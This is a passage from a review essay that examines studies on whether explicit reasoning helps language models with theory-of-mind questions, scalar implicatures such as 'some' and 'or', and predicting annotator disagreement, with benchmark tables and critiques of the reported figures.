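Kim and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions. Paraphrased ToMi contains reworded false-belief stories, and BigToM has short narratives about a person's desires, beliefs and actions. FANToM uses conversations that people join and leave, so they miss parts of what the others say. MMToM-QA describes someone searching a home for an object. The table gives the main score on each set as a percentage.

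| Model | Paraphrased ToMi | BigToM | FANToM | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.5 | 98.0 | 11.1 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, asked for a CoT | 67.0 | 98.0 | 40.7 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o, thought-tracing | 76.0 | 98.8 | 41.5 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o, thought-tracing and CoT | 74.3 | 99.2 | 54.7 | 69.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 64.0 | 97.2 | 1.9 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.3 | 96.8 | 37.9 | 49.0 |

GPT-4o with thought-tracing beat DeepSeek-R1 on all four tests and o3-mini on three. Kim and colleagues claim it also beat o3-mini on the fourth, MMToM-QA, but o3-mini at high reasoning effort scored 71.5%, higher than any version of GPT-4o. BigToM was too easy to show much difference between the models. These were leading models in early 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence of how thought-tracing would perform against current ones.

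One of GPT-4o's scores with ordinary CoT also looks wrong. The published MMToM-QA results are 82.3% on questions about beliefs, 56.1% on questions about goals, and 56.0% overall, but an average can't be lower than both of its parts. If the two parts are correct, the overall score should be about 69%, which would mean that thought-tracing added nothing on this test.

De Haan and colleagues reuse these FANToM scores as evidence for the argument about steadiness. A model gets credit only if it correctly answers every question of a given type about a conversation, so they interpret the wide gap between GPT-4o and the better reasoning models as a gap in consistency. But a gain in ability would produce the same pattern, because this scoring method magnifies any improvement. If a model answers five questions independently, raising its accuracy on each from 80% to 95% raises its chance of getting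 all five right from 33% to 77%.

The improvement on FANToM does not require reasoning training either. GPT-4o's score rose from 11.1% to 40.7% when the researchers asked it to think step by step, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's score. o3-mini, a reasoning model, got almost nothing right. Writing out steps helped on this test, but the scores don't show that learning to do so through RLVR helped further.

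Kim and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them. Without the step that infers what the character perceived, GPT-4o's score fell by 16.2 points on Paraphrased ToMi and 17.0 on FANToM. Without the weighting of hypotheses, it fell by 4.2 points on Paraphrased ToMi and did not fall on FANToM. Most of the benefit on these two tests therefore came from inferring what the character perceived. On MMToM-QA, which asks what a person is looking for, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 2 points without the perception step but 9 without the weighting.

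In another variant, the model corrected its previous hypotheses before writing new ones. This usually lowered scores, and GPT-4o's fell by about 4 points on each test. Revisions to an interpretation don't seem to help unless the story has added new information.

### Characters who know where the object is

Kim and colleagues found an odd pattern in how reasoning models handled Paraphrased ToMi. The test includes both false-belief and true-belief stories. In the true-belief stories, which ought to be easier, the character knows the object was moved and will look in the new place.

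| Model | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became nearly perfect on false beliefs and much worse on true ones, while its average stayed at about 64%. A model that always chose the old place would score 100% on false beliefs and 0% on true ones. So o3-mini was becoming more likely to answer as if the character had been deceived, rather than better at tracking what the character knew. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* likewise warns that simple shortcuts can solve many tests of theory of mind.

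The flower on the suitcase fits this pattern. Adu can see where the flower is, but the models treated Adu's belief as false. An inability to picture the scene would not explain why o3-mini got worse at true-belief stories when it reasoned for longer. However, de Haan and colleagues point out that o1 got better at true beliefs with more reasoning effort.

Kim and colleagues conclude that reasoning effort is unrelated to performance on these tests, but some of the scores they report rose with effort. Between low and high effort, o1 improved from 67.8% to 73.0% on Paraphrased ToMi and from 28.3% to 37.9% on FANToM, but barely changed on the other two tests. o3-mini improved from 55.0% to 71.5% on MMToM-QA.

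On Paraphrased ToMi, reasoning models wrote more for questions about beliefs than for factual questions. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on that test contained an average of 9.7 separate lines of thought, compared with 6.2 for its correct ones. On MMToM-QA the averages were almost the same, at 6.8 for wrong answers and 6.5 for correct ones. Kim and colleagues contrast these mixed results with mathematics and coding, where reasoning models do well, and infer that training on those subjects does not carry over to social reasoning. But they ran no mathematics tests themselves and mostly compared models from different companies. Their results do show that a reasoning model can do worse than an ordinary model that follows suitable steps.

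### Putting a judgement into words

In some psychology experiments, people became worse at recognising a face after describing its details. One explanation is that describing a face draws attention to separate features and away from how they fit together.

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used this research to predict where a CoT would harm language models and models that also process images. They tested six kinds of task on which deliberation makes people worse, and a CoT significantly reduced the models' performance on three: picking up statistical patterns implicitly, recognising images, and learning categories that have exceptions. The paper also reports that a CoT preserves or improves performance where verbal thinking helps people. None of the three harmful cases involves working out what somebody means or feels, and the other three tasks showed no clear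 drop, even though deliberation makes people worse at them.

Reading emotions might seem to rely on intuition, as recognising faces does, because tone and expression are hard to describe. Most people see it that way. In *Trust Your Gut or Think Carefully?* (2016), Ma-Kellams and Lerner asked 314 people online how they would coach an employee. When the aim was to get better at inferring other people's feelings, 74 of 100 recommended intuitive thinking over analytical thinking, compared with 46 of 108 when no aim was stated.

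The next three studies suggest that this belief is wrong. Ma-Kellams and Lerner recruited professionals from executive courses at Harvard. In one study, 72 of them held three-minute mock interviews in pairs, then rated their own emotions and their partner's on 20 items. They also solved three math puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the puzzles were about a quarter of a standard deviation more accurate about their partner's feelings.

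In a larger study, 449 participants looked at photographs of people's eyes and chose which of four words best described each person's state. Those who had solved all three puzzles averaged 26.4 correct answers out of 36, compared with 24.9 for those who had solved none, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The relationship between puzzle scores and accuracy was weak but remained after the researchers controlled for intelligence. The test's answer key is based on what observers agreed on, not what the people in the photographs felt.

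Neither study shows that careful thinking causes accuracy, so Ma-Kellams and Lerner randomly assigned 74 participants to write about a time when either intuition or careful reasoning had led them to a good outcome. In the mock interview that followed, the reasoning group rated their partners' emotions more accurately. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with the partner's own, compared with 0.66 in the intuition group, and were off by an average of 1.41 points per item on the five-point scale, compared with 1.59. Both differences are about half a standard deviation.

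This is fairly weak evidence for a causal effect. The *p*-values were 0.048 and 0.032, close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the sample was small. Without a neutral group, the experiment can't show whether careful thinking helped or intuition hurt. The participants wrote about an event in their own past, not about their partner, so the result doesn't contradict the research on describing faces. But it counts against the idea that people in an analytical frame of mind are naturally bad at reading others.

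Unlike someone in an interview, a model that receives only text sees no facial expressions that reasoning could distract it from. When the employee describes the supervisor's manner as "unusually cold", the model receives that description without the details it leaves out.

### Which questions benefit

There is good evidence that explicit steps help with deducible questions. They raised GPT-4o's scores on Paraphrased ToMi and FANToM and made Claude more reliable on altered stories. Newer models showed larger gains on the hardest nested-belief questions, although the models that Gong and colleagues tested under a tight token limit often did worse on HiToM. Both the number and the kind of steps matter. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) trained models to write short if-then rules connecting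 what a character perceives with what the character does, and these models outperformed ones that used ordinary thinking.

Favoured-reading questions show smaller and less consistent gains. MMToM-QA allows a comparison within one test because it includes questions about both what a person believes and what they are looking for. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score by 25.5 points on beliefs but only 7.1 on goals. In a related comparison, *Do large language models have a planning theory of mind?* (2025) found that o1-preview planned better than people when it already knew someone's preferences, but people did 11% better when they first had to find out what those preferences were. The study suggests that people recognised they needed to ask about the preferences.

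The evidence on indirect meaning is thinner and mixed. Explicit reasoning can help a model find the indirect meaning, but it can also produce a plausible justification for the literal one. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent, which require a model to revise its first, literal interpretation. It hurt on some other kinds of question, where the model replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one. Thinking also led to an error on a sarcasm story in Strange Stories. A boy is cleaning a kitchen when a pack of flour falls out of a cabinet and bursts. His father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" With thinking on, Claude considered sarcasm but concluded that the father had not yet noticed the mess. With thinking off, it got full marks on the sarcasm stories.

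None of these studies includes underdetermined questions, because every test has an answer key. Thought-tracing tracks four hypotheses and records a weight for each, which could suit such questions, but its final step merges them into a single account of what the character thinks. A user who asked about the supervisor would not see the weights unless somebody changed the program to show them.

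## Does thinking make models take people too literally?

Claude's misreading of the spilt flour was a single mistake about a sarcastic remark. Kou and colleagues looked for the same tendency systematically in 40 open reasoning models and seven closed ones. Thinking made 30 of the open models, and GPT-5, read "some" or "or" more literally. But it also made many of the same models better at understanding metaphors and indirect answers, so thinking doesn't push models towards literal readings in general.

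### One model, different amounts of thinking

In a typical question, a speaker says "Some boys play," and the model has to decide whether to infer that, in the speaker's view, some boys don't. A model that answers "yes" has taken the pragmatic reading, and a model that answers "no" has taken the literal one. The questions about "or" work the same way. Someone who says Ann plays the piano or the violin often conveys that she doesn't play both, although the sentence would still be true if she did.

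The researchers kept each model's weights fixed and changed only how much it thought. Each model answered with thinking turned off, with thinking stopped after a set number of tokens, and with thinking allowed to end by itself, up to 8,192 tokens. This maximum is four times the limit that complicates Gong and colleagues' results. For models whose thinking can't be turned off, the researchers inserted an empty thinking block or compared the lowest effort setting with the highest.

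For each question *i*, let *r*ᵢ be the share of the model's answers that take the pragmatic reading. The main measure, *R*, is the average of *r*ᵢ over all the questions, and the effect of thinking is

Δ*R* = *R*(unrestricted thinking) − *R*(thinking off)

If a model takes the pragmatic reading 60% of the time with thinking off and 40% with it on, Δ*R* is −20 percentage points. For "some" and "or", *R* measures how often the model chose the pragmatic reading, and neither reading counts as wrong. Questions about metaphors and indirect answers have an answer key, so *R* is accuracy.

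### Which inferences change

The table shows Δ*R* in percentage points for seven of the models.

| Model | "Some" | "Or" | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +2.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b (an open OpenAI model) | −30.8 | −24.7 | +3.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | −50.0 | −39.4 | +9.8 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | +10.0 |
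| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | +2.5 |

Qwen3-32B took "some" to mean "not all" about 65% of the time with thinking off and about 15% with it on. Among the 40 open models, 30 became significantly more literal on at least one of the two words, four became less literal, five showed no clear change, and one shifted only in one answer format. The main test had about 30 questions per word, so its margins of error were wide. But when the researchers repeated it with 300 questions per word on a smaller group of models, 47 of the 48 shifts they checked remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

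Five of the seven gains on indirect answers are too small to distinguish from chance. Other tests give better evidence that thinking helps here. In one, someone considering a new job is asked whether they want a new challenge and replies that they have been bored at work, which the model has to recognise as a yes. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on that test by 17.5 points. Its accuracy rose by 10.7 points on figurative language and 22.2 on presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted, as "Ann's brother rang" takes for granted that Ann has a brother. The gains on figurative language were significant in every Qwen3 model from 4 billion to 32 billion weights.

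A likely reason for the contrast is that the literal meaning of "I've been bored at work" doesn't answer the question, so a model that thinks about it has to look for an implied meaning. "Some boys play" is complete as it stands. "Some" and "or" also have exact definitions in logic, which a model can apply when it checks what follows from a statement. Words such as "adequate", which suggests "not good", have no such definition. Thinking made Qwen3-4B read them more literally, but it made the larger Qwen3 models read them slightly less literally or made little difference.

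### Models that move the other way

Thinking made both versions of DeepSeek-V4 read "some" less literally. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it also raised the rate of pragmatic readings of words like "adequate" by 41.7 points. But the researchers tested these models only with yes-or-no questions, and the results for Claude show why this limitation matters.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared to become much more pragmatic with thinking. But thinking also made it answer "yes" more often when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence, leaving nothing to interpret. When they reworded the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer, its rate of pragmatic answers on logical words fell by 13 points. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from a stronger preference for "yes". Claude Opus 4.8 became slightly more pragmatic under both wordings, so its shift seems to be real.

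The same check weakens the evidence for Qwen3-8B. On the reworded question, thinking made that model *more* pragmatic, by 22.7 points from near zero. GPT-5 also became more inclined to say "yes" with more effort. That should have raised its pragmatic rate on the original question, but the rate fell. On the reworded question, GPT-5's interpretation barely changed.

To avoid the problem, Kou and colleagues also used a format with three options: if the first sentence is true, the second must be true, may be true or false, or must be false. With thinking, 21 of 24 models became more literal on at least one of the words. A preference for "yes" or "no" can't explain this result, but the new format also changes the question. Whether a sentence *must* be true is a question about logical consequence, and the literal answer to it is correct. A model that gives that answer more often may be reasoning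 better about the question and still understand what speakers usually mean.

Averages can also hide opposite effects. On "some", Qwen3.8-27B became 16.7 points more literal with its default thinking and didn't change at medium effort. Thinking lowered its pragmatic rate by 59.7 points when both sentences contained a negation, but raised it by 56.2 points when only the first did, as in an inference from "Not all boys play" to "Some boys play".

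### Cutting a trace short

To find out when the reading changes, Kou and colleagues let a model write a complete trace, then cut it at various points between its start and its 2,048th token. At each cut they closed the thinking block and made the model answer.

With an empty reasoning trace, Qwen3-8B took the pragmatic reading of "some" 35.8% of the time. This rose to 52.0% after the first 128 tokens, about a paragraph, then fell to 1.1% by the end of the trace. The researchers call this pattern "entertain, then cancel". Capping the model's thinking from the outset gave a similar result. Compared with no thinking, a 128-token cap raised the pragmatic rate by 37.2 percentage points, but a 1,024-token cap lowered it by 21.8 points.

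In one trace, the model had to answer a related question, whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. It wrote that all elephants are mammals, but that the sentence is still true because "some" means "at least one". It then wrote that the sentence might not be the most precise description, returned to the point that it was true, and began to doubt that answer too.

Not every model follows the whole pattern. Qwen3-32B showed no early rise, and its pragmatic rate had fallen by 17.2 points after 128 tokens and by 56.7 points at the end. Skywork-OR1, another open model, became more literal within the first 32 tokens and then stayed level.

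The study also reports that 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces about "some" produced a pragmatic answer at an early cut and a literal one at the end. This figure probably exaggerates how often the model's interpretation really changed, because it counts a pragmatic answer at any of up to eight cuts. A model that randomly gave the pragmatic answer one time in five would give it at least once in eight cuts in 83% of traces. The averages don't have this problem, but they show what the model answers when interrupted, which may not be an interpretation it had already formed.

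The researchers predicted that the switch would come after words like "technically" or "strictly speaking", but such words came before it in only 20.6% of the traces with a switch, and they appeared in 39.1% of the traces without one.

### Do people need effort to reach "not all"?

The idea that a reading arises first and is cancelled later comes from a dispute about how people understand language. The linguist Stephen Levinson proposed that listeners automatically add "not all" to "some" and withdraw it if the context rules it out. Noveck and Sperber (2007) explain his reasoning in *The why and how of experimental pragmatics*. Pronouncing words is slow, so communication is faster if listeners fill in predictable meanings without having to work them out.

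Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory predicts the opposite. On this view, a listener starts from the literal meaning and goes further only if the result is worth the effort. For example, Henry has agreed to fetch the dessert for a dinner party as soon as guests start to arrive. If Jane shouts "Some of the guests have arrived", he knows it is time to go, and it doesn't matter whether all of them are there. If he had asked whether everyone had come, he would take the same sentence to mean that they hadn't.

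The two theories predict different response times. If people infer "not all" automatically, those who settle on the literal reading should take at least as long as those who don't, because they have to cancel the inference. If the inference takes effort, the people who make it should be slower.

Bott and Noveck (2004), in *Some utterances are underinformative*, tested this with sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals", which is literally true but false if "some" means "some but not all". Participants were slower and less accurate when told to use the "not all" reading, even when both readings required the same response, so a general slowness to say "false" doesn't explain the result. Without instructions, the participants who answered "false" took the longest. More people gave the "not all" answer when they had more time.

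Eye-tracking experiments have produced conflicting results. *Processing Scalar Implicature* (Degen and Tanenhaus, 2014) describes one by Yi Ting Huang and Jesse Snedeker, in which people looked at pictures of two girls, one with two of the four socks and one with all three soccer balls. When people were told to point to the girl with "all of the soccer balls", their eyes settled on her 200 to 400 milliseconds after they heard "all". With "some of the socks", they took 1,000 to 1,200 milliseconds. But a similar experiment by Daniel Grodner and colleagues found no such delay.

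Degen and Tanenhaus suspected that the difference arose because Huang and Snedeker had mixed in sentences with exact numbers. Someone who can say "two of the socks" has less reason to say "some". To test this, they showed people a machine that dropped some or all of its 13 gumballs, followed by sentences such as "You got some of the gumballs." People found "some" less natural for one, two or three gumballs, and even less so when other sentences gave exact numbers. The less natural it was, the more slowly they responded. Degen and Tanenhaus conclude that neither reading always comes first, and that the speed of the inference depends on how strongly the context supports it. Huang and Snedeker (2018), in *Some inferences still take time*, continue to argue that the inference is delayed.

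Kou and colleagues argue that their models fit Levinson's account better than the effort account, because more thinking led the models to draw fewer implicatures from "some" and "or". The fit is loose, because Qwen3-8B took the pragmatic reading only about a third of the time without thinking, too rarely for a default, and the early rise in its pragmatic rate is what the effort account predicts. People give fewer "not all" answers when they have to remember something else at the same time. When the researchers placed 2,048 words of unrelated text before the question, the pragmatic rate fell in Qwen3-8B but rose in Qwen3-14B.

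Writing a thinking trace may also have little in common with a person's mental effort, since a model with thinking off still does a lot of computation for every token. If the two are comparable, Bott and Noveck's participants became less literal when they had more time to think, while most of the models became more literal with thinking on.

### Taking an implicature back

A listener also has to notice when a speaker withdraws an implicature. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImplicatureX, a 271-item test of this. In one item, a speaker says that some places "really nail them for tax", which suggests that not all places do. The speaker then adds, "i think they all do that now".

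A model *recognises* an implicature if it gives the implied statement a higher probability than its negation. It recognises the *cancellation* if that probability falls at all after the speaker's second remark. The table shows the percentage of the 46 items about "some" that each model got right, with thinking off and then on.

| Model | Recognition | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 100.0 → 100.0 | 30.4 → 82.6 |
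| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 → 80.4 | 82.6 → 95.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.1 → 58.7 | 67.4 → 97.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.7 → 93.5 | 97.8 → 97.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.4 → 67.4 | 89.1 → 91.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.1 → 82.6 | 87.0 → 93.5 |
| People | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Thinking mostly lowered recognition and raised cancellation. Some differences were tiny. Qwen3-32B's recognition fell by one item and GPT-5.4's by three. The Qwen3 models could think for only 512 tokens. When Kou and colleagues removed that limit, Qwen3-8B's recognition fell further, to 65.2%, compared with 100% with thinking off.

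High recognition scores with thinking off may not reflect much understanding. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues hid the speaker's sentence and asked only about the implied statement, two of the large models still accepted all 46 statements about "some". A model that defaults to "some but not all" whatever the speaker says will recognise every implicature but have trouble abandoning any of them. Qwen3-4B showed this pattern with thinking off. Some of the lost recognition may therefore come from models relying less on this default and more on the words they are given. The prompt's "true or false" wording may also encourage a strict reading.

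ImplicatureX's results on indirect meaning are less encouraging than those from Kou and colleagues' tests. Fifty of its items come from recorded telephone conversations. In one, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", implying that they play there. People recognised 78% of these implicatures. Qwen3-32B recognised 48% with thinking off and 42% with it on, and GPT-5.4 recognised 44% either way. On short written exchanges, thinking raised both models' scores by a few points but lowered Qwen3-14B's from 67.4% to 52.8%.

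### Is a literal reading a mistake?

If a sentence permits two readings, a model that switches from one to the other hasn't necessarily got worse. Bull-Morales, Noveck and Bott (2026), in *Most pragmatic responses to underinformative some-statements are associated with scalar implicatures*, describe both "true" and "false" as justified answers to "Some elephants are mammals", and say that researchers use such sentences for that reason. Kou and colleagues accept this, so they measure which reading a model chooses instead of its accuracy.

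Their questions also provide very little context. A speaker who says "Some teenagers criticize Guy" can't have asked every teenager, so a listener might reasonably conclude nothing about the rest. The researchers planned to compare the models' readings with how often people make such inferences, but didn't do so. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether, or how far, thinking moved the models away from ordinary human judgement on these sentences.

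The answers are also somewhat hard to interpret. Mikhail Kissine and Philippe De Brabanter reported in 2023 that people who call such a sentence false often don't choose "some, but not all" when asked what it means. Bull-Morales and colleagues ran three experiments with a simpler task, in which people judged the sentence and then picked a paraphrase. The two choices matched more often than chance, though not for everyone. A model's "no" may likewise come from something other than a literal reading of "some".

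However, context can make one reading clearly better, and Kou and colleagues tested this too. They wrote scenarios in which the speaker had checked either every object or only a few. A panel of annotators reviewed 24 of these scenarios. If all the objects had the property, the panel considered "some" misleading from a speaker who had checked every object, but acceptable from one who had checked only a few. A good listener should therefore infer "not all" much more often when the speaker has checked every object.

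Most of the models hardly made this distinction. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B inferred "not all" only 4.2 points more often when the speaker had checked everything. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did much better, but its gap shrank from 84.0 points at low effort to 62.5 at high effort. That decline is harder to justify as a legitimate choice between readings, because the model was making less use of a fact that should affect its answer. This result comes from only one model, though, and the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models had almost no sensitivity to this fact for thinking to reduce.

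The literal reading can also cause practical problems. Suppose a user writes, "I've told some of my family about the diagnosis." A model that reads this literally, leaving open whether the whole family knows, might suggest discussing treatment over a family dinner. In other cases the literal reading is safer. An engineer who hears that "some of the tests failed" may be wise to check whether all of them did.

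### Answering from the early part of the trace

If the pragmatic reading appears early in a trace and disappears later, a program could take the early answer. Kou and colleagues tried this on two models with eight billion weights. For questions about what the speaker of a sentence with "some" or "or" believed, the program used the model's answer after 128 tokens of thinking, and otherwise it used the answer from the full trace.

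On questions where the pragmatic reading counted as correct, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 20.5%. The other model, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, improved from 2.2% to 8.1%. The average score across all the questions rose by only 1.4 points, because the method didn't affect most of them. For the same reason, it couldn't lower accuracy on questions that called for a literal answer.

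This is a modest result. A plain instruction in the prompt raised the overall score more, by 2.3 points, though it hardly helped with "some" and "or". The early-answer method also depends on recognising from the wording which questions need it. It was chosen after two rounds of exploration, and four other remedies specified in advance failed to meet the researchers' own criteria.

In one of the failed remedies, the researchers began the model's trace with a fixed sentence about what the speaker intends to convey. Qwen3.5-9B then took the pragmatic reading of "some" 44.9% of the time, compared with 1.3% with ordinary thinking and 39.7% with thinking off. A sentence of the same length about careful step-by-step reasoning raised the figure only to 11.5%. The effect was weaker in the other models, but it suggests that the shift toward literal readings depends partly on what a model thinks about,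 not just how long it thinks.

### Which training makes the default literal?

Kou and colleagues predicted that RLVR would be the source of literal readings. They compared how models at different training stages read "some" without a thinking trace, and the results were mixed. The largest drop in pragmatic readings came with SFT on thinking traces in Olmo 3 and with preference tuning in Tülu 3. The table shows the percentage of pragmatic readings before and after reinforcement learning in five cases.

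| Starting point | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base model (mathematics only) | 75.6 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base model (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 41.0 | 43.6 |
| Tülu 3 after preference tuning | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Olmo 2 after preference tuning | 37.2 | 24.4 |
| Olmo 3 Think after SFT and preference tuning | 53.8 | 32.1 |

Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model barely changed the reading of "some" in Qwen2.5 or Olmo 3, so rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to be enough to make a model literal. But in two of the three models that had already been through other training, the pragmatic reading became less common during reinforcement learning. In Olmo 3 Think it declined steadily, to 47.4% after 100 steps, 41.0% after 500 and 32.1% at the end. Kou and colleagues emphasise the earlier stages in their summary and give little weight to these later declines.

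The reward could therefore still contribute in a model that has already learned to write long traces. The comparison can't isolate the effect of rewards for mathematics, because Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning also covered general chat. Imitating traces doesn't always have the same effect either. A Qwen2.5 model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 read "some" pragmatically 85.9% of the time, about twice as often as its base model.

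Thinking can make a model more literal even if the model itself never went through reinforcement learning. MiMo-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, became 60.3 points more literal with thinking after SFT alone, and 44.9 points more literal with thinking after reinforcement learning. The Llama models that imitate DeepSeek-R1 also showed large shifts, but they learned from the traces of a model trained with RLVR, so they may have copied habits that the reward produced in that model.

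As reinforcement learning made Olmo 3 Think's answers without thinking more literal, the additional drop caused by thinking shrank from 32.1 points to 2.6. The Qwen3-8B experiment in which reinforcement learning also affected the non-thinking mode suggests that Olmo 3's short answers may have picked up a habit from its long traces. A researcher who tested only the finished model would find that thinking barely changed how it read "some", and could wrongly conclude that training hadn't changed it either.

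## Can reasoning models tell when people will disagree?

Listeners can disagree about a sentence such as "Some boys play" without any of them being wrong. Similar disagreements arise when annotators, people paid to label texts, mark posts as hateful, sarcastic or sad. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict these disagreements and concluded that reasoning models are worse at it than ordinary ones. Their scores support the narrower conclusion that reasoning models underestimated how evenly people were divided on the most disputed posts. The reasoning models were about as good as ordinary models at identifying which posts would divide people.

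### Why annotators disagree

Suppose someone comments "They never change" under a news story about a religious festival, and five annotators have to decide whether the comment is hateful. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists three sources of disagreement, all of which could apply here. The guidelines may not specify whether contempt without an insult counts as hate. The text is ambiguous, since "they" could mean the worshippers or the festivals. The annotators also have different backgrounds, and one who belongs to the religion may have heard the phrase used as a taunt.

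If three of five annotators call a comment hateful, a dataset that keeps only the majority label records it as hateful, just as if all five had agreed. Anyone who trains or tests a model on that label can't tell the two cases apart. A website that wants human moderators to review contested posts needs the information the majority label removes.

Some disagreement between annotators comes from carelessness. To limit its effect, Ni and colleagues used only items with at least four annotators. They included an item in their disputed set only if at least two annotators disagreed with the majority, because two people are much less likely than one to have both clicked the wrong button.

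### Two ways to score a prediction

Let *p* be the share of annotators who call a post hateful, and *p̂* the share that a model predicts. The variance *p*(1 − *p*) is 0 when the annotators all agree and peaks at 0.25 when they split evenly.

*Variance correlation* is the correlation, across all posts, between *p*(1 − *p*) and *p̂*(1 − *p̂*). It is high when the model predicts more disagreement on the posts where people disagree more. *Distributional alignment* is the average of |*p* − *p̂*|. Despite its name, it measures a distance, so lower is better.

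The table applies both measures to three invented posts, each with ten annotators. The variances are in brackets.

| | People | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 0.1 (0.09) | 0.9 (0.09) | 0.3 (0.21) | 0 (0) |
| Post 2 | 0.6 (0.24) | 0.4 (0.24) | 0.7 (0.21) | 1 (0) |
| Post 3 | 0.8 (0.16) | 0.2 (0.16) | 0.6 (0.24) | 1 (0) |
| Variance correlation | | 1.00 | −0.04 | undefined |
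| Distributional alignment | | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Model Y's predictions are off by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, an average of 0.17. Its variance correlation is −0.04, calculated from the difference between each variance and the mean of its column. These differences are −0.073, 0.077 and −0.003 for the people and −0.01, −0.01 and 0.02 for the model. Multiplying them in pairs and adding the products gives −0.0001, which is then divided by 0.0026, the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared differences.

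Model X perfectly identifies which posts divide people but reverses the sides. Model Y's predictions are fairly close on every post but don't show which is the most contested. Model Z always assigns all probability to the majority's answer. Its variance correlation is undefined because it never predicts disagreement, yet its average distance is less than half of Model X's.

### Five pairs of models

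Ni and colleagues used five datasets covering three tasks. One contains posts that may be hate speech. Three come from a single collection of posts and are for identifying whether a post expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. The last contains people's judgements of which chatbot responses are more helpful.

The researchers compared five pairs of models, ranging from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each pair had a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 series and an ordinary RLHF model built on the same base. The ordinary models answered both with and without a chain of thought. Every prompt included the annotators' guidelines and asked the model to consider why people might disagree, and half of the prompts also included five worked examples. The researchers tested each pair on five datasets with both kinds of prompt, which gave 50 matched comparisons.

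The models gave better predictions when the researchers asked directly for a percentage than when they asked ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. This is expected because a model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split should output the majority's label all ten times. The results below come from the direct question.

| Test | Comparisons won by the reasoning model |
|---|---|
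| Variance correlation, 1,000 random items per dataset | 40% |
| Distributional alignment, the same random items | 62% |
| Distributional alignment, 200 disputed items per dataset | 18% |

On the disputed items, at least a third of the annotators disagreed with the majority. Chain-of-thought reasoning improved the ordinary models' predictions on these items in 70% of comparisons. The researchers also made the reasoning models think for longer by replacing the end-of-trace marker with "Wait" once or twice, but this rarely produced a significant improvement.

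The published scores for individual models show that a reasoning model counted as the winner only if it beat the ordinary model both with and without a CoT. If all three setups were equally good, each would win about a third of the time, so a win rate of 18% is poor, 40% is unremarkable and 62% is a clear success. On the disputed items, the reasoning models beat ordinary models without a CoT in about 25 of the 50 comparisons, but beat ordinary models with a CoT in only about 11. The evidence therefore best supports the claim that a short CoT from an ordinary model works better than a reasoning model's long trace.

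The disputed items also favour models that answer close to 50%. Since the minority always made up at least a third, answering "50%" every time would be off by at most 0.167. None of the three groups of language models had an average error below 0.19 on any dataset. The reasoning models seem to have given more extreme percentages, which increased their error on disputed posts but reduced it on the random ones, where people mostly agreed.

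### Small models trained on human labels

Ni and colleagues also trained two much smaller models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, to predict the share of annotators who would choose a label. They used up to 2,000 items from each source, including how annotators split on each one. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and human shares on disputed emotion posts, for prompts without examples.

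| | Positive | Negative | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, no CoT | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.223 |
| Ordinary models, CoT | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.193 |
| Reasoning models | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| ModernBERT | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.138 |

ModernBERT's scores are about what cautious answers near 50% would get, so this table alone doesn't show that it recognises disagreement. The random items provide better evidence. On hate speech, DeBERTa's variance correlation was 0.554, compared with 0.461 for the best language model, and it also led on all three kinds of emotion. On chatbot responses, however, its correlation was only 0.020, compared with 0.230 for the best language model. Training on human labels that keep the disagreement can evidently help a small model predict disagreement better than much larger models do, though not on every task.

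### Guidelines and backgrounds

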